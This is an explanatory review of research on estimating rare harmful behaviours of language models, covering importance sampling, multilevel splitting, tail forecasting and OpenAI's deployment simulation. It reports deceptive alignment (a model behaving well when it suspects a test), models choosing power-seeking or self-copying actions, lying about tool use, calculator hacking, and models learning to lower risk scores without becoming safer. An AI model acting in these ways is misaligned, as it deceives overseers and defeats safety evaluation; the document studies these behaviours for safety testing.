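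Wu and Hilton compared all four methods on transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The eight input distributions included random hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. In every test, the rare output was a particular token that the model ranked as most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

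Both forms of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the method based on the score gap. That method was barely better than using one well-chosen estimate for every token. Of the two forms of importance sampling, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied between distributions. For example, the random walk did well on hexadecimal digits and the gradient method on Spanish text.

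### The argument for methods that do not search

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, which continued to pursue activation extrapolation even though the method lost this comparison. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the most dangerous failures may be ones that no search can find. Its example is an engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. Developers would normally have a red team (people who try to make the model misbehave) look for inputs that lead to such suggestions, then train the model on those inputs. If the team finds none, the model may still fail for users who try more inputs or search harder.

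The centre proposes treating the red team's procedure as an input distribution. The developer can then ask how likely the procedure is to produce a catastrophic input. That probability may be above zero even if the team has never found such an input. Wu and Hilton illustrate the possible advantage over searching with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that gives one particular hash, but anyone can estimate that hash's probability by treating the hashes as random.

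The centre worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well whenever it suspects a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, but perhaps too rarely for any red team to notice. The centre argues that even a rough estimate of the probability that a model produces a catastrophic plan could reveal the deception. Such plans are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident. The deceptive model's probability of producing one would be much higher, even if it were still tiny.

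The centre shows how an estimate might work without examples by supposing that an action is catastrophic only if 20 features inside the model are all active at once. If each is active on 1 in 100 inputs, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic action is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. But independence is least plausible in the case that worries the centre most, where the model decides to cause harm and that decision activates all 20 features together. If the model makes that decision on one in a million inputs, the true probability is at least one in a million. A useful method would have to find this common cause inside the model.

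The proposal also requires a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, which the centre says it doesn't yet know how to build. The proposal assumes the detector would need too much compute to run on every output after release. If the detector could check every output, the developer could block whatever it flagged and would have much less need for the estimate.

Wu and Hilton give another reason to keep working on activation extrapolation. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability that it produces a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause bad outputs and training on them, which developers already do. Activation extrapolation would allow a new kind of training that could reduce failures nobody had found.

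In 2024 the centre acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. The following year it adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling, according to Eric (2025), a researcher there. Hilton and others have since achieved this for wide networks with random weights, including for some rare events, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. These networks are untrained, so it is still unclear whether the approach will work on language models.

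### Multilevel splitting

A tester can also reach a rare event in stages. In adaptive multilevel splitting, the tester first finds inputs that go part of the way towards the event, then looks among similar inputs for ones that go further. The probability of the event is the product of the probabilities of the stages:

$$\Pr(E) = \Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2 \mid E_1)\cdots\Pr(E_m \mid E_{m-1})$$

Each event in the chain contains the next, and the last, $E_m$, is the rare event $E$. If there are six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, then $E$ has a probability of one in a million, and the tester can measure each stage's probability with a moderate number of samples.

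*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a closely related method to estimate the probability that a prompt will produce an extremely long answer from a commercial model. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 100 that produced the longest answers. They then built a new set of 1,000 by making small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that brought the answer's length below the threshold. They repeated this process until enough answers reached 20,000 tokens.

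| Stage | Minimum length of answer | Share of the current set that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of about 1 in 3,000, using 3,700 prompts in total. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced only one or two such answers on average. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In nearly all of its longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text.

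The researchers checked the method against plain sampling in four cases, all with openly available models. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

Splitting works well for answer length because length varies by degrees, so the tester can tell which prompts are getting closer to the rare output. It would help much less with Hilton's model that changes its behaviour in 2032, if inputs dated 2031 looked no worse than inputs dated 2025. A tester who can see inside the model may have a better measure of progress, such as how far the target token's score is below the highest-scoring token's.

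### Which errors cost more

Parulekar and Liu used this score gap to apply splitting to a model's internal values. Unlike text, which changes only in whole tokens, these values can change by tiny amounts, which makes it easier to move gradually towards a rare output. They fitted a distribution to the values that ordinary inputs produce, then sampled from it in stages, requiring a smaller gap each time. Their distribution had heavier tails than a normal curve, and versions with a normal curve typically had about five times the error score in tuning experiments.

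They tested the splitting method on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, again for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, the two importance samplers often found no input that produced the output, so their estimates were zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. The splitting method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

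The choice of the best method depends on how a tester scores these errors. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. For estimates 100 times too low or too high, the penalties are 94 and 3.6, respectively. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester outside an experiment doesn't know the true probabilities and so can't make this adjustment. The adjustment may account for some of importance sampling's lead in the original ranking.

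Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the two were penalized about equally, their splitting method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat the splitting method because most of its errors were overestimates.

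They suggest that an auditor looking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while someone for whom false alarms are a serious problem may prefer the splitting method. But a method that tends to overestimate doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and they say explicitly that their own estimates are not certified bounds. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, as it was for hexadecimal digits, where some estimates were far too low. The method may also reach internal values that no text could produce.

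The remaining errors were large, with a standard deviation across tokens that ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Only a small part of this came from uncertainty about the true probabilities. If a token had a probability of 1 in a billion, about four of Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs would produce it, which would give the estimate of its true probability a standard error of about 48%.

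### Rare answers to a single request

The experiments on small models estimate how often random inputs lead to one particular token. Angell and colleagues instead fix the request and estimate its elicitation probability for a full harmful answer. The weights are then much easier to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer.

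For the altered distribution, they used a version of each model changed to answer harmfully more often. They drew answers from the altered model and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The main difficulty was making the altered model harmful in the same ways as the original. If it mostly gives harmful answers that the original would hardly ever write, their weights are tiny, and the estimate depends on the few answers that happen to have large weights. The researchers therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that best matched the original model's harmful answers.

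The five models tested had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The method's estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. The method also worked on 20 leading questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for made-up facts. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

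These checks cover only probabilities that plain sampling can measure. The researchers drew 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful samples. Some of their estimates, including one of about 5 in a trillion, are far too low to check this way, so the comparison doesn't show whether they are accurate.

Faster estimates let the researchers measure how much a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading hatred of foreigners, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users chose among the 25 rewordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original.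 A precise estimate for one request is therefore little help in predicting the probability for the same question in other words, let alone for everything users will ask. The researchers also used a statistical technique for extrapolating extremes to predict, from their estimates, the highest probability among requests they had held back.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. It also depends on a grader, and when real failures are very rare, the grader's false alarms can outnumber them. The researchers tested only single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. They describe how to extend the method to longer conversations, but that would require a simulated user to respond to each answer.

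### Writing down the input distribution

Researchers can now estimate probabilities down to about 1 in a billion for single tokens in very small models, with large errors, and to about 1 in 10,000 for whole answers from larger ones. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic example of a dangerous output, since a developer could filter it out. The failures that worry people involve long answers or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest defining such a failure by asking a second model a fixed question, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs, and counting the failure as having happened if the model gives a particular reply. The probability would then be well defined, but only as reliable as the second model's judgement.

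Any estimate over many inputs also requires choosing an input distribution, and a different choice can change the result greatly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* generated prompts by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a model's vocabulary. When the strings came from the vocabulary of Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, 54.5% of them made that model write at least 20,000 tokens. With another model's vocabulary, the figure was 0.93%. Few users type such strings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. The paper says its figures allow comparisons between models under the same conditions but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

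It would be more realistic to have another model generate the inputs, as Wu and Hilton suggest. Angell and colleagues similarly propose building a model of ordinary users. The estimate would then depend on whether the generator produces the rare, dangerous inputs as often as real people do. In the drug-dose example, badly phrased questions lead to a dangerous answer in one in a million conversations. If the generator produces these questions a thousand times less often than real users do, even a perfect calculation will put their contribution at one in a billion.

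## Forecasting the worst inputs at large scale from a small test

A developer with a random sample of real inputs does not need to write down the distribution they came from. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such samples to forecast how a model would respond to far more inputs than they had tested.

The method measures the probability that each test input will produce the dangerous behaviour (its elicitation probability), even if the behaviour never occurs during the test. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is about one in a million among 100 inputs and about one in 100,000 among 1,000 inputs. The tester can then extend the trend to larger numbers of inputs without having seen a failure.

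### Three measures of risk

Suppose a model will receive $n$ inputs, with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest of these probabilities, $\max_i p_i$.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one input produces the behaviour when the model answers each input once, $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$.

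Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 10,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency is zero, because no input passes the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one input has a probability of 90% and the other 9,999 have zero, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 90%, and the behaviour frequency is 1 in 10,000.

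Behaviour frequency counts the inputs that reliably produce a behaviour, not how often the behaviour occurs. Aggregate risk is closer to the frequency of harm because it depends on every input's probability of producing a dangerous answer. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of dangerous answers.

### From ten scores to a forecast

All three forecasts depend on $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The tester estimates it as follows:

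1. Draw $m$ test inputs at random and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back to a valid probability.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share $S$ of all inputs that score at least as high as each one. For the highest of 1,000 scores this share is about 1 in 1,000, and for the tenth highest about 1 in 100.
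4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log S = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the share $1/n$ and read off the score.

At the score $\psi_n$ that one input in $n$ reaches, $S$ equals $1/n$, so $-\log n = a\psi_n + b$. Solving for the score gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The paper prints the formula with $\log n - b$ instead of $\log n + b$, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tests the method on other models, uses $\log n + b$, as in the derivation here.

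For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1% reach an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach 1 in 100,000. If the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line between these points, the forecast is:

| Share of inputs | $-\log p$ | Score | Elicitation probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 11.5 | −2.44 | 1 in 100,000 |
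| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 9.6 | −2.26 | 6.8 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 8.0 | −2.08 | 3.4 in 10,000 |

Each time the inputs become ten times rarer, the score rises by 0.18, which multiplies $-\log p$ by 5/6. The top input out of 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 3.4 in 10,000, whereas the formula as printed would give 98%.

To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw $n$ elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for common inputs and the line for rarer ones. In the example, the top 1% of inputs would together produce about 0.006 dangerous answers in 100,000 uses, about 18 times as many as the single worst input. A developer who looked only at the worst-query risk would therefore greatly underestimate how often the behaviour occurs.

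### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples, gives some reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest of many independent values, once suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) explains that each corresponds to a type of tail. In a Gumbel-type tail, the share of inputs above a score falls exponentially as the score rises. In a heavy tail it falls more slowly, and in a bounded tail it reaches zero at some maximum score.

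The straight line follows from the Gumbel distribution, under which a value exceeds $\psi$ with probability

$$1-\exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ sets the location of the distribution and $\beta$ its spread. For high scores this probability is very close to $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$, whose logarithm, $-\psi/\beta + \mu/\beta$, is a straight line in $\psi$ with slope $a = -1/\beta$ and intercept $b = \mu/\beta$.

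Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel type with an analogy to training. The logarithm of a language model's average error on new text falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Trying more inputs and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of search, so the highest score might improve in a similar way. They offer the analogy as an intuition, and it does not show that any particular model's scores will follow a straight line.

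Even if the scores belong to the Gumbel type, the line may bend within the range that matters. Normally distributed scores belong to this type, but their tail straightens very gradually. If the scores in the example follow a normal curve through the same two tested points, the highest-scoring input among 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of 1.7 in 10,000, half the forecast. A heavy tail would instead make the forecast too low.

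A rare kind of input that the test misses can cause a much larger error. If 1 in 20,000 inputs uses an unusual wording that produces a dangerous answer 10% of the time, a test of 1,000 inputs will probably include none of them, while 100,000 uses will almost certainly include at least one. The tester would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.034% when the true figure is 10%, about 300 times higher. The ten highest test scores might still fit the line perfectly, because they all came from ordinary inputs.

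Ten scores are also too few to reveal the type of tail. Zhou measured the toxicity of language models' answers and estimated a number that describes the tail's shape, which is zero for the Gumbel type and positive for heavy tails. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou based the estimate on the 100 most toxic answers. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the estimate from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard test showed no problem with the fit. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. With only ten extreme values, the formula Zhou uses gives a standard error of roughly 0.3, even if the true number is zero.

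Zhou's results give some support for rescaling probabilities before fitting a tail. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity scores appeared to have heavy tails because many scores were close to the maximum of 1. After a transformation removed the limits, the most extreme 1% of scores in all four models had light tails, close to the Gumbel type. However, these scores were for single answers, and elicitation probabilities may have differently shaped tails.

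### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against large sets of inputs they had held back. For the misuse tests, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The researchers calculated how likely each of four Anthropic models was to answer every request with one fixed sentence containing some of the harmful information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts for the worst request with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

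Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test for misaligned actions. Each question offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet a choice between an acceptable action and one that would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The inputs that varied were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before users begin talking to it. Here the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose the misaligned action under a given system prompt.

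The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a normal curve to the scores of all the test inputs and uses it to predict the highest scores. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
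| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For misuse, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so most of it came from a minority of very bad forecasts. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with 86% of those from 900 requests to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

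The researchers forecast behaviour frequency only when no test input had passed the threshold. In that case, simple counting with the rule of three gives only an upper bound, which is 3 in 1,000 for a test of 1,000 inputs. The line gave an estimate, which was off by an average factor of about 6 for misuse and 11 for misaligned actions.

The worst-query errors for misaligned actions are small partly because many of the probabilities were already high, and a probability can't rise above 1. When no test input had a probability above 50%, the average error was 0.19 powers of ten, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

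The log-normal method's larger errors do not prove that the tail is straight, because the two methods also use different data. The log-normal method uses all the inputs, most of which are far from producing the behaviour, while the straight-line method uses only the ten highest-scoring ones. A curve fitted to the highest scores might have predicted as well as the straight line, but the researchers did not test this.

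The line underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse in 34% of forecasts, while the log-normal method did so in 72%. For misaligned actions, the line was too low 24% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method should be too low half the time, so the line's forecasts tend to be too high. A tester who knew $Q(n)$ exactly and used it as the forecast would be too low about 63% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one of $n$ independent inputs exceeds $Q(n)$.

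Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this upward bias to how the method places the ten scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but the average rarity of that score on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800. The method misplaces the tenth-highest score by only about 5%. The line therefore rises too quickly with rarity, and the error grows as the tester extends it. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias, but not the random error in each forecast.

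Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes a single run of the model, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead drew 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. They used only topics on which the model had seemed fairly safe at first. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. When at least one request in use had a probability above 50% but none in the test did, the forecast was also above 50% in three-quarters of cases. Drawing so many answers takes a lot of computation, and the researchers suggest importance sampling as a way to reduce it.

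Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the held-back group was only 2.3 times as large as the sample, and nearly every original request had rewordings in both.

### Tests on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum found larger problems when they applied the method to prompts written by real users. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in the moderation data of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, for eleven openly available models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

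With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model (median over 200 random draws). Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

These figures probably overstate the method's usual error. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 test inputs, and their forecasts improved with larger tests. The figures also use the worst deployment size for each model, where the errors are larger than at a typical size. But the results do show that the method can underestimate on requests written by people, even though it tended to overestimate on requests written by a model.

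In another experiment with WildChat prompts, the forecasts covered ten times as many prompts as the test. For the probability of a harmful word, they were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. For reply length and a toxicity score, they were too high on average at all three sizes. The likely reason is that these scores have a maximum, and the straight line continues past it. Because the error can change direction with the size of the test, a developer can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

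Schwarzer and Niekum also tried training models to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly divided a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their first attempts ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, but a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that such training can make the risk score less informative, since a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

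### Extending the line to real use

Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs and the deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Developers could approximately meet this condition by sampling recent traffic, as long as people keep using the model in the same way. The method does not cover attackers who change their requests in response to the model's answers.

A slight difference between the test and deployment distributions can matter, because the forecast depends on the rarest inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. In the password game, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. The forecast's squared error was about 4.5 times as large as when both sets came from the same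 mix.

The worst-query checks covered deployments at most 900 times as large as the test. Forecasting a day of a billion uses from a test of 1,000 inputs would require extending the line by a factor of a million. Small differences in the shape of the tail grow with distance, although Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In the worked example, the straight line predicts a worst-query risk of 2.1% for a billion inputs, while the normal curve through the same tested points gives 0.32%. That is a difference of nearly a factor of 7, compared with a factor of 2 at 100,000 inputs. Because errors of a factor of ten were common, checks at the smaller size could easily fail to distinguish the two.

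The forecasts are also single numbers with no uncertainty range, though Jones and colleagues list a range as something to add. It would often be wide. For a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the error that would remain even if the tail were exactly straight. A typical error was equivalent to misjudging the rarity of the worst input by a factor of 25. A range calculated this way would not account for the chance that the tail bends or that the test missed a dangerous kind of input.

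Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update the forecast after release. A developer who has tested 1,000 inputs could forecast the worst of the next 10,000, measure the elicitation probabilities of those inputs as they arrive, and refit the line before relying on it for 100,000. This would reveal a bend in the tail or a new kind of input sooner than waiting for a harmful answer would. The developer would have to keep measuring the probabilities, though, which takes a lot of compute when it requires many answers per input.

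## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's failures

When a failure is common enough to show up in a sample of real use, developers can estimate its rate without extrapolating. In deployment simulation, a developer uses an unreleased model to replay past conversations and counts the bad replies. Their share of all replies is the forecast for the model's failure rate after release, and the developer can check that forecast within weeks.

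Williams and colleagues presented the method in June 2026. Three of them had described a predecessor, called production evaluations, in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, included a pilot version of the forecasts.

### The procedure

The developer takes these steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is called the prefix.
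2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real service.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a grader for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

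Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

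The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, each with written instructions for one category. The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so comparing the two may not reveal its mistakes. If a grader misses 40% of hateful replies, both rates will be 40% too low and can still match. The comparison after release therefore tests how well a developer can predict the rate the grader will measure, which may differ from the true rate.

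### How close the forecasts came

The researchers measured errors as ratios. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 15 and a forecast of 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. That was the median error across the three releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a public summary of the work. The largest errors were much bigger, as some of the results for GPT-5.4 show:

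| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast suggested that GPT-5.4 would almost stop doing this, but the rate tripled and ended up 21 times as high as predicted. Chance can't explain the gap, because in the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations the researchers had to replay, the forecast rate corresponds to three or four cases and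 the measured rate to about 70.

Forecasts and outcomes were strongly correlated across all three releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But the measured rates for GPT-5.4 alone ranged from 2 to 322 in 100,000, so any forecast that ranks the common behaviours above the rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcomes.

A developer may care more about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test made up of conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at the 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

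Three of the older test's six misses were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to the test's extremism prompts, so its score stayed the same while the real rate rose or fell. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7. The ties show a weakness of small, fixed tests, but we can learn little from them about how well such a test works when models fail some of its prompts.

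A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

### Comparison with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Before running their test, Williams and colleagues publicly filed (preregistered) their method and their hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support the hypothesis. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

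The published rates for GPT-5.4 suggest the same. The median error works out at about 1.5 for both the simulation and GPT-5.2's old rates. The largest error was 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates.

The score measures how improbable the observed count is under a forecast. For a forecast rate $p$, and $K$ flagged replies out of $N$, it is

$$-\big(K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big)$$

and lower is better. Misses on common behaviours can change this score far more than misses on rare ones, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and gained almost as much on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

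Williams and colleagues explain the result partly by the similarity of the two models. Many rates hardly changed, so a forecast of no change was already accurate for them, and the simulation's own bias hurt its predictions most in those categories. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The method is therefore most useful when a new model differs a lot from the old one, but it also raises false alarms about behaviours that stay the same.

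The timing of the forecasts further weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so the outcomes could not have influenced the revision. But the revised forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

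After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors that had favoured the simulation. A programming mistake had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts worse. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look like a poor forecast.

| Stage | Closer than GPT-5.2's rates | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
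|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here p is the chance of an average score at least this favourable to the simulation if neither forecast were really better. The corrected p-value against Challenging Prompts is still below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say the result does not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the forecasts preregistered but does not mention the revision or the failed test against the old rates.

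The revision seems to have made the forecast worse for at least one category, harassment. The figure in the GPT-5.4 system card was equivalent to 46.6 in 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the measured rate was 63.4.

### Imperfect simulation and changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because people send the new model different inputs. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any difference between the failure rate in that replay and the real rate must come from the simulation or from chance, since the model and the inputs are the same.

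Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it replays its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the effect of using old inputs, and the second is the effect of the imperfect simulation. If old inputs double the rate and the simulation halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

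The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulation must have lowered the rate by a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they ran the model through different software from the real service, a difference they say they have since fixed.

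This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will type. But the comparison covers only one model change, between two versions that people probably used in similar ways.

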